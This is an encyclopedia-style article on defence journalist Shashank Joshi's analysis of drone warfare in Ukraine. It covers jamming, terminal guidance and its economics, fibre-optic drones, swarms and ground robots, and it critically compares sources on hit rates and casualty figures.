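# Shashank Joshi on drones, electronic warfare and the push to autonomy in Ukraine

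## Shashank Joshi's work and the battlefield he describes

Shashank Joshi is a journalist and military analyst who was defence editor of The Economist for nearly eight years. Much of his reporting on the war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 covers what drones have done to soldiers at the front, how radio jamming stops drones, and how manufacturers have responded with software that lets a drone complete part of its task without a pilot. Soldiers, manufacturers and scholars disagree about how much of this counts as autonomy. Joshi thinks the changes are large, but he has warned more than once against attributing them to drones alone.

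Joshi came to journalism from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think-tank in London. He joined The Economist in 2018 and became its Washington bureau chief in 2026, according to Roush (2026), in *Joshi named Washington bureau chief for The Economist*. According to RUSI's biographical page, *Shashank Joshi*, he wrote or co-wrote more than 30 cover stories and produced a monthly video podcast, Inside Defence, and a weekly newsletter, the War Room, from 2023 to 2026.

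### Which words are his

The Economist prints most articles without bylines, which makes it harder to establish what any one of its journalists thinks. It says it does this because journalists often write together, editors sometimes rework an article heavily, and the staff debate the paper's opinion pieces, known as leaders, in open meetings. Special reports are an exception and name their author once, at the start. The paper also identifies its journalists in audio and video.

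That leaves a fair amount of work that is certainly Joshi's. In July 2023 he published a seven-chapter special report, *Warfare after Ukraine*. Its opening essay, *The war in Ukraine shows how technology is changing the battlefield* (2023), ran in print as "Ypres with AI". He has also given long interviews and written and spoken for other outlets. His farewell essay as defence editor appeared on 28 May 2026 as *Easier to start, harder to win*, with the web headline *The dangerous delusion of modern warfare* (2026).

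The essay identifies its author only as "our defence editor". The Economist named Joshi in a newsletter, *Smart tech is making war a dumber choice*, which also credited him with that week's leader. But a leader gives the paper's collective view, whoever drafts it. It is safer to credit Joshi only with what carries his name, what he has said aloud, and what the paper marked as the defence editor's work while he held the post, and to attribute everything else to The Economist. The dates of his tenure matter because the paper hired a British Army officer, Alex Turner, to take over as defence editor in September 2026, as Roush (2026) reported in *The Economist hires Turner as defense editor*.

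### The FPV drone and its radio links

People use "drone" for very different machines. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, distinguished three in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine*: large aircraft that launch missiles from high altitude, small quadcopters that watch the ground, and one-way attack weapons that destroy themselves on the target. The FPV, or "first-person view", drone is usually a small one-way attack weapon. Its camera sends live video by radio to the pilot's goggles, and the pilot steers the drone by radio until it hits something. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes such drones pursuing anything that moves along the front line, including civilians on their way to work.

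Flying an attack drone takes several people. Rob Lee, a former US Marine who studies the Russian armed forces and often visits the Ukrainian front, described the usual crew to Joshi on the podcast ChinaTalk in October 2025. An engineer prepares the explosive, a pilot flies the drone, and a co-pilot often navigates. A fourth soldier may fly a Mavic, a Chinese commercial quadcopter, to spot the target and guide the pilot to it.

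The pilot needs one radio link to steer the drone and another to see its video, and either can fail. A jammer transmits noise on a receiver's frequency so that the receiver cannot pick out the signal. The command receiver is on the drone, so a jammer near the target is most likely to work late in the flight, when the drone is close to the jammer and far from the pilot. The video receiver is at the pilot's end, so an enemy has to jam the signal there. The video can also break up without jamming, when the drone dives and trees or hills come between it and the antenna. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview from February 2025, Joshi stressed that pilots do not know when the jamming will start, which is one reason that average crews miss so often.

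Friendly signals also interfere with drones. Lee said that in early 2023 crews had so few frequencies to choose from that they could not fly many FPVs near one another.

Jamming also works on weapons that navigate by satellite. Joshi gave the example of Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by GPS, in *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023), a chapter of his special report. Ukrainian gunners had come to expect every shell to hit. In March 2023 the shells began to miss, and weeks went by without a successful strike. According to his farewell essay, Excalibur's hit rate fell from 70% to 6% within a few months. Engineers have since found two main ways for an FPV to overcome jamming: a fibre-optic cable, which replaces the radio link, and software that takes over for the last part of the flight.

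### Three abilities called autonomy

A drone with that software can steer itself to a target that a human has chosen. Lee said the operator points the camera at something and clicks a button, and the drone more or less follows it. He would not call this AI, although he noted that some people do.

Finding a target unaided is a much larger step. The operator would send the drone to a square on the map, and the software would identify what was worth attacking there. Lee said in October 2025 that developers were trying to build this, but that he did not know how soon they would succeed. He also doubted that Ukraine had much immediate need for it, since its pilots were mostly hunting one or two infantrymen at a time.

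Drones may also coordinate with one another. Joshi uses the word "swarm" only when each drone is communicating with the others, not whenever many are in the air at once.

These abilities can exist separately. A drone can follow a tank without any link to other drones, and a group of drones can share information while humans pick every target. Reports of "AI drones" are therefore hard to interpret unless they specify the ability. The drone maker interviewed in Latent Space's *The Fourth Law* uses a finer scale with five levels, from guidance during the final approach to full autonomy.

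Joshi divides military AI into insight, autonomy and decision support. Insight is intelligence work, such as searching satellite images for Russian tanks. Autonomy is a machine's ability to get from one place to another, or to do some other task, with less human supervision or none. His leading example is the guidance software that lets drones in Ukraine get past jamming, which he called "a huge deal". Decision support means helping commanders to organise and synchronise a battle. It might join sensors to weapons for a single company of soldiers, or fuse phone records, radar images and satellite data into one picture of a whole theatre of war. Joshi admitted that decision support is hard to define, but he told ChinaTalk that anyone looking for transformative uses of AI should look there most carefully.

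### Tactical transparency

Joshi's farewell essay takes the same view. He considers the growing visibility of forces on the battlefield, which he calls tactical transparency, the defining technological trend in warfare over his eight years in the job. He says this transparency is partial, sporadic and open to challenge. It depends on more and better sensors, precision firepower, and networks that carry usable data from the sensors to the weapons.

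Joshi writes that reducing this to drones is "an oversimplification". Armies can also scatter sensors on the ground or mount them on soldiers and vehicles, and they can use other guided weapons or make clever use of unguided ones. All of this depends on the people and machines that pass on information and make decisions. Drones mislead observers because they can give one operator both a sensor and a weapon, which makes a whole system look like a single object. Joshi thinks military thinkers have made this mistake before, by crediting weapons with "the advantages that accrue to the systems which use them best".

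Joshi had discussed the same three elements in his 2023 special report, which opened with the Soviet generals of the 1970s. They saw America combining sensors, long-range precision weapons and networks, and called the result the "reconnaissance-strike complex". Joshi argued that year that mass still counted, although many American thinkers had expected the complex to bring quick victories.

The essay describes a "kill zone" along the front that was once 5km deep and by 2026 was often closer to 30km. Joshi attributes it to mass-produced drones together with artillery, fortifications, satellite communications and extensive pilot training. In February 2026 Ukrainian soldiers trying to join comrades in Myrnohrad, a town in Donetsk, could not drive in because Russian drones would have caught them. They had to creep through forests, which could take weeks, and they might not get out for months.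 In the first three months of the year, Ukrainian forces used ground robots, whose jobs include evacuating the wounded, for more than 24,000 missions.

The essay's main dispute is whether other armies should expect the same. Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, argues that large-scale manoeuvre, in which armies advance by speed and shock, will stay "unattainable" until robots fight robots. Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, replies that the scale of the sensor revolution is "easy to exaggerate". History offers Biddle some support, since Russian jammers helped to end the early success of both Excalibur and the Bayraktar TB2, a large Turkish drone. Joshi accepts that lasers and other new defences may shift the balance again.

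William Owen, who edits Military Strategy Magazine and advises the British army, goes further, arguing that better armies would never have become stuck. He says a force with first-rate Israeli equipment and training would find $3,000 FPVs "mostly, if not completely, irrelevant" against an opponent of Russia's or Ukraine's standard.

Franz-Stefan Gady, an Austrian military expert, replies with the example of Lebanon, where Israel had control of the air and excellent surveillance, yet its soldiers still had to clear villages on foot and take casualties. He thinks air superiority has become both harder to win and less useful, because cheap drones dominate the air below about 4,000 metres whatever happens above it. Joshi partly agrees with Owen, conceding that the Israelis were not deadlocked in Lebanon and that they answered Hizbullah's fibre-optic drones by pushing their offensive deeper.

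Owen's claim is hard to test directly, since no army of the kind he describes has fought Russia, but the indirect evidence in the essay seems to count against him. Ukrainian drone operators helped test NATO's plans in an Estonian exercise in 2025, and Sweden held a similar exercise in 2026. Both went badly for the alliance, and a Swedish official said of the second, "We failed and failed dramatically". Biddle himself watched a well-equipped American brigade train in California and judged it "systematically deficient", with command posts and supply sites dangerously exposed. Exercises are limited evidence of how an army would fare in war, and the Swedish official added that losing was the point. Still, good equipment and conventional training had evidently not prepared these units for drones.

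Lee's position lies between Zaluzhny's and Owen's. He thinks an attacker can create "pockets of superiority" by blinding, shelling and striking the enemy's drone crews in one place for a limited time, after weeks of preparation. Armour could then push five or ten kilometres past the front line and perhaps start a rout. When Joshi wrote, Lee expected successful armoured advances of this kind before the end of 2026.

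### Counting what drones do

People most often illustrate the importance of drones by citing their share of casualties, which many now put at about 80%. Lee told ChinaTalk that his estimate came from a summer visit to the front, where he asked more than 15 battalion and brigade commanders, or their intelligence officers, what percentage of current casualties drones were causing. The answers ranged from 75% to 95%, and 80% was the most common. Zaluzhny has also endorsed the figure, though Joshi advised treating his views with some caution because Zaluzhny was then based in London.

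This figure summarizes informed guesses, and nobody has produced a full count. Lee thinks it is a decent estimate for both sides, but notes that brigade commanders do not see every casualty, including many from long-range rockets. The estimate also covers every kind of drone, including quadcopters that drop grenades. The interview in *The Fourth Law* gives a similar figure, 70–80%, for FPVs alone. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing, and a drone maker has an interest in how high the number is. In his farewell essay, Joshi more cautiously attributes only "a significant fraction" of Russian losses to FPVs.

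Drones' share of casualties also depends on how the armies are fighting. One brigade commander told Lee that artillery had caused 90% of casualties in the summer of 2023. Since then Russian infantry have begun moving in ones and twos, and it makes little sense to fire artillery at a single soldier when a drone could be used instead. Artillery still has the advantage against larger attacks. When North Korean troops assaulted Ukrainian positions in Russia's Kursk province, Russian reconnaissance drones at first kept Ukrainian artillery from firing effectively. Once it could do so again, it inflicted heavy losses, and the North Koreans switched to smaller groups. Lee therefore warns against assuming that drones would cause 80% of casualties in a war involving NATO.

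Even in Ukraine, drones and artillery do much of their killing together. Shells strip the leaves and branches from tree lines, so drones can drop grenades on the men beneath. Fear of shelling also pushes infantry onto predictable routes, which drones can mine. Drones find targets for the guns and correct their fire. Joshi calls the two "symbiotic", or nearly so, and thinks it a mistake to quote the 80% figure without that context. Counting casualties only by the weapon that struck last would leave out most of what the other contributed.

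Drones are also limited against armour. Ilya Sekirin, a drone operator who has advised Ukraine's high command, asks in Joshi's essay why anyone would still send a tank when a few dozen ground robots, with drones in support, cost the same. Joshi answers with a case from Lee's fieldwork. In May 2025 Ukraine's 20th Mechanised Brigade needed more than 60 FPVs to stop two "turtle tanks", armoured vehicles with heavy improvised protection against drones. One stopped only when its gearbox failed, and the drone commander told Lee that it would otherwise have reached the Ukrainian line. A video taken afterwards showed many FPVs caught in the wiring around its hull.

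It is a single episode, and Lee described the vehicles as unusually well built. He also said that FPVs and drone-laid mines account for more than half of the losses in armoured assaults. At the essay's price of $3,000 each, 60 drones cost about $180,000, very little for two tanks. The greater burden was skilled labour, since every attack needed a crew within reach and a pilot who could keep control until impact.

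## Jamming and the short-range drone that finishes its own attack

Jamming is one of the main reasons pilots lose control before impact, and it has also affected weapons far more expensive than the FPV. In his farewell essay, Joshi names two, the Bayraktar TB2 drone and the Excalibur artillery shell. The evidence that jamming affected them is good for Excalibur but rather thin for the TB2.

### The TB2 and Excalibur

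Ukraine has lost nearly all of its TB2s. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) attributes this to conventional air defences, which large reusable drones could not survive. When the fighting moved to the Donbas, Justin Bronk, who studies air power at RUSI, predicted in the institute's *Battle for drone supremacy in struggle for control of Donbas region* that Ukraine would use its TB2s sparingly because Russian air defences were better there.

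Joshi claimed that jammers helped to end the TB2's early success. They may have, but air defences seem to have mattered more. The website Military Machine, a weak source, mentions reports that the Krasukha-4, a Russian truck-mounted jammer, made the TB2 less effective in the first months of the war. But The Economist noted in an explainer that the TB2 has electronic filters against jamming, which consumer drones lack.

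Other sources also report that Excalibur's hit rate collapsed. In *Too Critical to Fail*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Patt (2024) gave the same fall as Joshi's essay, from 70% to 6%. Patt said it took six weeks and credited the example to Jack Watling, an expert on land warfare at RUSI. The Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, described confidential Ukrainian assessments in which the rate also fell below 10%, but over months.

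According to The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*, Ukraine received Excalibur in March 2022, a full year before the failures began, so the six weeks can hardly be counted from the shell's first use. Most likely, the shell worked well for about a year and then failed quickly once Russia had found a countermeasure.

Most accounts say the Russians jammed Excalibur's GPS, but The Economist thought in 2023 that they had more likely jammed the shell's radar fuze, which tells it when to explode. A Western official told the paper that Excalibur was by then hitting its targets again. The Ukrainian assessments of the existing versions were much gloomier, and Ukraine's military stopped using the shell.

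Engineers can respond to jamming by changing a weapon's software or frequencies, but the enemy then adapts. Patt said a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before someone has to reprogram or replace it. He also said Ukrainian units able to rewrite their own drone software achieved about 50% "efficiency", while units that relied on companies for changes struggled to reach 20%. He did not define efficiency, but the gap suggests that good technical support could improve results considerably while drones still depended on radio. Terminal guidance instead removes the need for a radio link at the end of the drone's flight.

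### How the software completes an attack

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think-tank in Washington, describes the method. Russian forces often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200–300 metres. The pilot therefore flies the drone towards the target by radio as usual, finds the target on the video feed, and marks it before the drone comes within the jammer's range.

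Software on the drone then takes over the flying. In a system that CSIS saw demonstrated, one algorithm tracks the target from image to image, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline as it moves. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues towards the marked object. In another widely used system, the pilot can still make small corrections while the link lasts.

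Guidance also deals with problems other than jamming, such as hills and trees that block the signal. CSIS adds that the signal can lag by two or three seconds, which makes it very hard to steer a drone into a moving vehicle by hand.

But the pilot needs a working link until lock-on. Russia also has large jammers that cover much wider areas, and if one cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, the software has nothing to follow. A longer lock-on range helps because the pilot can hand over control sooner. The range depends on the camera, the weather and the size of the target, so the longest distances developers quote are not typical.

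### What a hit costs

The Economist's *Racing drones are being made into precision bombs*, a February 2024 podcast with Joshi among its guests, described both armies as still trying to add this kind of software to their drones. A year later, on ChinaTalk, Joshi said that an average pilot hit the target perhaps 15–20% of the time, and that a highly trained pilot in an elite unit could reach 70–75%. He put the rate with guidance above 80%. The software took over for the last 100–300 metres, and in some cases for as much as 2km. Soldiers could learn to use it in about 30 minutes.

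Joshi got the rates for human pilots from interviews with FPV operators, and said the rest was what he was seeing from the companies and other groups building the systems. None of it came from a controlled trial, and the developers had an obvious interest in the result.

Joshi argued that terminal guidance "looks very narrow" but has large consequences. If more drones hit, each kill costs less, which matters a great deal in a war of attrition. Jammers lose much of their value. An army can also replace its losses faster if new operators need little training, and Joshi thought this especially important for Europe's small armies, which have few reserves. Horowitz agreed, saying that people had seen the case for using autonomy against jamming for decades, but only Ukraine had shown it working on a large scale.

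The claim about cost is easy to check with some simple arithmetic. Suppose that every drone has the same chance p of hitting, whatever happened to the drones before it. A crew then needs 1/p drones for each hit on average, so a 20% pilot uses five and an 80% system uses 1.25. Let c be the price of a drone and m the price of the guidance, and let guidance raise the hit rate from p₁ to p₂. Guidance makes each hit cheaper if

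(c + m)/p₂ < c/p₁

The guidance is therefore worth at most c(p₂/p₁ − 1). The table applies this formula to Joshi's figures, with a $500 drone and a guided hit rate of 80%.

| Pilot's hit rate without guidance | Drones per hit | Cost per hit | Most that guidance is worth per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | $3,333 | $2,167 |
| 20% | 5 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| 70% | 1.4 | $714 | $71 |
| 75% | 1.3 | $667 | $33 |

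CSIS reported that one company's module, a camera and a small computer board with software, cost around $50 to $100. At $100, it would cut the cost per hit from $2,500 to $750 for a pilot who hits 20% of the time, but raise it from $667 to $750 for one who hits 75% of the time. By Joshi's numbers, then, guidance does little for the best pilots, and most of the gain comes from making up for skill that average pilots lack.

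The value of guidance also rises in proportion to the drone's price. A basic model costs about $500. RUSI's *How cheap drones are transforming warfare in Ukraine* (2024), an excerpt from an article in The Economist, explains why some cost more. Watling and his colleagues argued that an FPV with a good chance of destroying armour needs a better radio, a large antenna, infrared sensors for night missions and enough thrust to carry 5kg of explosive. On a $3,000 drone, guidance would be worth $200 even to the 75% pilot.

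The calculation also leaves out labour. Lee told ChinaTalk that FPV crews often walk the last two or three kilometres to their position carrying all their equipment. If c includes the crew's time and risk, guidance is worth more to every pilot. At $1,500 per attempt, the $100 module would break even for the 75% pilot.

CSIS gives a range for training time similar to Joshi's, from 30 minutes to a day. But Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, said in Latent Space's *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones* that learning to pilot an FPV takes a couple of months. With terminal guidance alone, a human still flies the drone to the target area, sometimes for 30km. A pilot can probably learn the lock-on function in half an hour, but needs much longer to learn the rest of the job.

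A drone that finishes its own attack still needs an engineer to prepare the explosive and a soldier to spot the target. Guidance saves manpower mainly by reducing the number of attempts. By Joshi's figures, a crew that needed five flights for a hit would need one or two, and could spend the remaining time on other targets.

### Hits, kills and starting counts

CSIS found almost the same improvement as Joshi, with the success rate rising from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. One or two drones could do what had previously taken eight or nine. CSIS described strikes as "three to four times more likely to succeed", which is cautious, because a rise from 15% to 75% would be fivefold.

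The agreement between CSIS and Joshi is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may well be repeating a belief common among the people who build and use the systems. CSIS based its report on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, several of whom confirmed the figures, and Joshi was talking to the same kinds of people at about the same time.

CSIS and Joshi differ on how often the best pilots succeed, which greatly changes how much guidance is worth. Frontline operators told the CSIS researcher that most missions with cheap FPVs succeed only 10–15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually manage 30–50%. For a pilot who hits half the time, guidance on a $500 drone would be worth up to $300, several times the reported price of the module. If CSIS is right about skilled pilots, nearly every pilot should want it.

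According to The Economist's *Ukraine’s embrace of drone warfare has paid off* (2025), RUSI found that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPVs fail to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the target's location. The remaining 20–40% overlaps with the estimates for unguided drones, but it cannot be used to check the rate for guided drones, because RUSI was describing the whole FPV fleet at a time when few of the drones had guidance.

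RUSI seems to count every drone launched, but it is less clear which drones developers count. Azhnyuk listed many ways a mission can fail, including mechanical faults, pilots getting lost, and jamming of the video signal long before the drone reaches its target. Terminal guidance cannot prevent any of these. If a developer counts only drones that achieved lock-on, the success rate will be much higher than if it counts all launches. For example, if 60% of drones achieve lock-on and 80% of those hit, the success rate is 80% after lock-on but 48% for all launches.

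Guidance would still be a bargain for average pilots if only 48% of launches hit. For a pilot who hits with 20% of launches unaided, it would be worth paying up to $700 to add guidance to a $500 drone. So Joshi's argument about cost does not depend on the 80% figure being exactly right, although the size of the improvement does.

RUSI also found that most FPVs that get through fail to destroy armoured vehicles, though they are good at wounding infantry. Combined with its estimate of how many get through, this means that fewer than 20% of FPVs launched at armour destroy it, and perhaps fewer than 10%. RUSI still credited short-range drones with 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems, a share that was high partly because Ukraine was short of guns and shells. A Ukrainian officer told RUSI that it took hours to stop one tank with an FPV, whereas five precision-guided shells had knocked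 out three tanks in two minutes after a drone found them.

Guidance may not help much with this problem. CSIS reported that operators expect it to hit within a "reasonable" radius, which is usually enough to strike a tank but not its weakest point. A very good pilot might aim for that point by hand. If guided hits were even 7% less likely to destroy the target, the gain from 75% to 80% would disappear. For an average pilot, who rarely hits at all, a less precise hit is still a large improvement.

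### Whether to call it AI

Joshi described terminal guidance as AI object recognition, but Lee, as the previous section noted, would not call it AI. Some of these systems use neural networks, so the term is a reasonable description of their engineering. But the software can follow a marked truck without identifying it as a truck, and a person has already decided to attack it.

CSIS's view of this guidance is close to Lee's. It uses the word AI freely but concluded that autonomy in the American military's sense, a system pursuing goals on its own in complex surroundings, was not yet present on the battlefield. Lee accepted that guidance helps when the video feed fails, which is all Joshi's argument about cost requires. The label matters more when people treat guidance as evidence that drones are already choosing whom to attack.

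### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives commands through a thin cable that it unwinds behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot still has a picture when the drone drops behind a hill, and can keep choosing where to strike until impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot can do this only while the radio link lasts.

The main drawback of fibre-optic cable is its weight. Azhnyuk said that 20km of cable adds about 3kg, so the crew needs a bigger drone, which can then carry only one or two kilograms of explosive. The cable also slows the drone's turns. He thought 30km was probably the limit, but many FPV strikes were by then taking place at 30–40km. Azhnyuk sells the competing product, but his companies' equipment also works on fibre-optic drones, and the added weight is a real problem.

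Price also became a problem in early 2026. Azhnyuk said cable went from $4 to $32 per kilometre within a few months because builders of AI data centres were buying the same fibre. That raised the price of 20km of cable from $80 to $640, more than the $400–500 he gave for an ordinary drone. For a pilot who hits the target with 20% of $500 drones, the cable at its old price would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate to just over 23%. At the new price, the hit rate would have to reach about 46%, not counting the cost of a larger drone.

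A fibre-optic cable protects the link, but every drone still needs a skilled pilot, and guidance replaces some of that skill. Azhnyuk pointed out that an army could combine the two. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale, but Azhnyuk thought Ukraine had mostly caught up by early 2026. He said he knew what share of the damage fibre-optic and autonomous FPVs each caused, but would not disclose it.

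### How widely Ukraine used guidance by late 2026

Few drones had such guidance when the first hit rates appeared. CSIS reported that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half of one per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Joshi's figures from February 2025 were therefore for a promising technology still in limited use, and the high hit rates may have come from unusually capable units or units with close manufacturer support.

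Use then grew quickly. Lee said in October 2025 that FPVs had some form of terminal guidance "in many cases". Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that large-scale use began in 2025 on FPVs and in 2026 on fixed-wing drones, which attack supply routes farther behind the front. Axe contrasts this with the experience of Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian FPV team from late 2024 to early 2025 and left disillusioned, partly because jamming affected the drones so badly. Axe thinks guidance has since "largely solved" that problem.

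Azhnyuk said in 2026 that his companies sold cameras and guidance to more than 200 Ukrainian drone makers. He also said that terminal guidance had raised one brigade's success rate from 20% to 71% and extended the zone in which it could reliably destroy the enemy from 3km to 10km. The result is close to what Joshi and CSIS reported, but it is a seller's account of one satisfied customer. The number of client firms also gives little indication of how many drones carry the equipment, since a firm may fit it to only a few of its models.

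There seems to be no public count of guided drones. Azhnyuk put Ukraine's 2025 production of FPVs at about 4 million. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that Ukraine had allocated around €30 billion to buy 9 million drones in 2026. That is an average of more than €3,300 each, so the total must include many drones that cost far more than a basic FPV. An order the size of the 2024 one would be about 0.1 per cent of those purchases. If guidance is now as common as Axe and Azhnyuk suggest, Ukraine must be fitting it to at least hundreds of thousands of drones a year.

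## Swarms and drones that choose their own targets

Terminal guidance has made pilots more accurate but has not replaced them. Bateman and Feldstein (2026) agreed in the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Every War Is Now a Drone War* that most drones in Ukraine still had a pilot each, and that single operators were not yet commanding whole swarms.

On ChinaTalk in early 2025, Joshi asked Horowitz a question he often hears from readers: where are the swarms "that we were promised"? He admitted the question might be a little ungrateful, since people soon take one advance for granted and ask for the next.

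### What a swarm would add

Joshi defines a swarm as a group of drones that communicate with one another, but people often use the word more loosely. Feldstein, for instance, spoke of drones "swarming a target" when he meant only that an army had sent a lot of them.

In October 2025, Joshi gave ChinaTalk the example of Brimstone, a missile that Britain has supplied to Ukraine and that the Ukrainians fire from trucks. As Joshi describes it, each Brimstone in a salvo can observe what the others are doing, so if one picks a tank, another picks a different tank and the salvo wastes fewer missiles. Engineers designed Brimstone about two decades ago, so coordination between weapons and weapons that pick their own targets are both old ideas, but nobody had clearly shown that cheap drones could do the same in large numbers.

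Joshi also thinks a swarm could overwhelm an enemy's defences and would need far fewer pilots. He imagined one pilot selecting a target and launching hundreds of drones that make their own way to it. An army normally needs a crew of four to fly a single FPV.

### Radio links between drones

He objects that "physics is a thing". Drones in a swarm have to message one another in flight, normally by radio. Those messages may escape the jamming aimed at the pilot's control signal, because they use a different frequency and strength. But the drones are close together, and the more of them there are, the more their signals interfere with one another.

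The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of drones. A group of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five drones have 10 and fifty have 1,225. Designers can avoid most of these links by having each drone communicate only with its neighbours, which pass messages on. Lee said that Ukrainians were working on such "mesh" networks, but that only a few companies, such as Silvus, made strong enough radios, and these were expensive and scarce. So the obstacle seems to be partly physics and partly the price of good radios, which could fall.

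Horowitz questioned whether armies under heavy jamming would want swarms at all. He suggested that one person might oversee perhaps 50 weapons, each of which flies the last two kilometres by itself. If those weapons communicated, the enemy could jam or hack the signal, which is the problem autonomy was supposed to solve. He therefore thought armies might prefer large numbers of independent drones.

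Drones that can't communicate may hit the same target more than once. If ten vehicles are in the open and each drone hits one at random, n drones will hit 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) different vehicles on average. Ten drones would hit about 6.5, and it would take 22 to hit nine. If the drones could divide the targets among themselves, nine would be enough. At $500 per drone, 22 would cost $11,000 and nine would cost $4,500, so the ability to coordinate would be worth up to about $720 extra per drone.

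That is a substantial benefit, but it disappears if jamming breaks the links, or if the crew already knows where the vehicles are and can therefore assign a different one to each drone before launch. Coordination in flight is most valuable when the drones have to find their targets themselves. Horowitz's objection might not apply if a swarm divided up its targets outside the jammers' range and then attacked without communicating, although Russia's larger jammers would make this harder.

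### When a drone becomes a cruise missile

Joshi also doubts that a drone able to do all this would be a new kind of weapon. On ChinaTalk, he described one with long range and a large payload that could fly in any weather, resist jamming and communicate with the rest of its swarm. "Congratulations, you've invented a cruise missile," he said. He granted that it might be cheaper than existing ones, but said it would still be only "a very decent cruise missile".

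The remark is a good reason to doubt that a $500 drone could gain all these abilities and still cost $500. Another guest similarly described a trade-off between capability, cost and survivability, and predicted that swarms would appear when somebody solved it.

Joshi's argument doesn't establish how much cheaper such a weapon could be, which may matter more than what to call it. Horowitz put the price of an advanced American cruise missile at around $3m. In a May 2026 interview on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, Lee described the Hornet, a drone from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company, Perennial Autonomy. It costs less than $5,000 and was hitting trucks 50–100km behind the front. For the price of one cruise missile, an army could buy about 600 Hornets. They could not do the missile's job, because they carry much less explosive, but no army would fire a $3m missile at a truck. A large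 enough fall in price therefore changes which targets are worth attacking, even if the engineering is familiar.

Bateman made nearly the same comparison as Joshi but drew a more alarming conclusion. He called a small attack quadcopter "essentially a micro cruise missile" and worried that any armed group could get one for a few hundred dollars.

### Swarms in 2026

Lee was sceptical about timing, saying in October 2025 that people had been telling him for two years that swarms would arrive "this year". Joshi says little about swarms in his farewell essay, so his remarks in that conversation are probably still his fullest public statement on them.

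Developers have since become more careful about dates. Lee had mentioned Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that makes software for coordinating drones, but did not know how well it was doing. Kryzhanivska (2026) interviewed the company that spring for *Drone warfare in Ukraine*. She saw clear progress, but nobody she spoke to would predict when the change would be complete. Swarmer told her its goal was to replace all drone operators.

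A more modest approach keeps the pilots but shares them among more drones. *Ukranian Drones*, a republished account by a reporter who spent 18 months visiting manufacturers, test ranges and frontline units, describes software that connects several drones to one app. Pilots can pass control of a drone to one another or arrange the drones into a tightly timed attack. The software is probably Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, or something much like it. The reporter calls it "a step toward computer-managed swarms", which seems right. It could save a good deal of labour, but the drones are not yet a swarm by Joshi's definition, because people decide which drone attacks what and the drones need a link only to the app.

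Others say that swarms are already in use. Defense One's *‘It’s drones fighting drones’* (2026) interviewed Max Maslii, a captain in Ukraine's air-defence forces, about the country's use of "robot swarms". Washington Technology's *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (2026) credits Ukraine with combining swarming, autonomy and ground robots to recapture territory. Both may be right in a loose sense of "swarm". Many air and ground drones working together under separate pilots can be very effective, but they would not count as a swarm under Joshi's definition.

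Ukrainian officials also describe coordination as a work in progress. The Associated Press interviewed Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, in April 2026. Newsday, which carried the interview, reported that developers were still testing tools for coordinated swarms. Particle.news' *Ukraine Accelerates Battlefield AI With Push Toward Autonomous Drones* reports that Tsvok expected a networked battlefield on which smart weapons coordinate to take three to five years to build. Joshi's and Lee's caution about swarms has held up fairly well so far.

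### Empty fields and crowded cities

Even a drone that needs no radio has to recognise its target. Joshi told ChinaTalk that how hard that is depends heavily on clutter, meaning what else is in the area. In the emptied parts of the Donbas, he said, anything that moves will be a Russian military vehicle, and nobody is going to hit a school bus by accident. He thought ships in the Taiwan Strait would be similarly easy to pick out during an invasion. He was much less confident about fighting in Tallinn, Taipei, Gaza or Beirut, and worried about how long autonomy would take to become good enough for such places.

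The contrast is sound, but Joshi probably overstated how empty the Donbas is. Civilians still travel to work near parts of the front. The two armies are also mixed together. Lee described Russian soldiers walking 10km past the front line, and Ukrainian infantry with orders to let them pass unless they have to fight. Software that can recognise a soldier would still have to tell Russians from Ukrainians. This is easier with vehicles far behind the front, where nearly every military truck is Russian.

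Horowitz agreed with Joshi about cities, saying urban warfare was the last place anyone would see autonomous weapons. They differed more over aircraft. Joshi said Britain's Royal Air Force did not think an autonomous fighter would be viable before 2040. He admitted this might be "ultra conservative", but pointed out that air forces have to decide now what to build for 2040, before they know how good the software will be.

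Horowitz bet that militaries underestimate how quickly AI will advance, but he added that they might be right about how long it takes to design and build a new aircraft with today's procurement and factories. So the RAF could be right about the date even if the software is ready many years earlier. Small drones in Ukraine are poor evidence either way, because their makers can change a design in weeks, which an air force cannot do.

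### Ground robots

Communication is a bigger problem for ground robots than for flying drones. Lee told ChinaTalk that a flying drone usually has a fairly clear line to its antenna, while hills, buildings and the curvature of the Earth get in the way of a robot on the ground. Crews often need a drone overhead to relay the signal. Some robots use Starlink, the satellite internet service, but it does not work under trees, so woods that hide a robot from Russian drones can also cut its connection. Signal range, rather than battery life, limits how far a robot can go.

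Losing the signal is especially serious when a robot is evacuating a wounded soldier, who may be left alone in the open. Fighting with a robot is also difficult, because the camera shakes, which makes it hard to aim, and the crew usually needs another drone to see where the shots land. In October 2025, Lee said, roughly 90% of ground-robot missions were for logistics.

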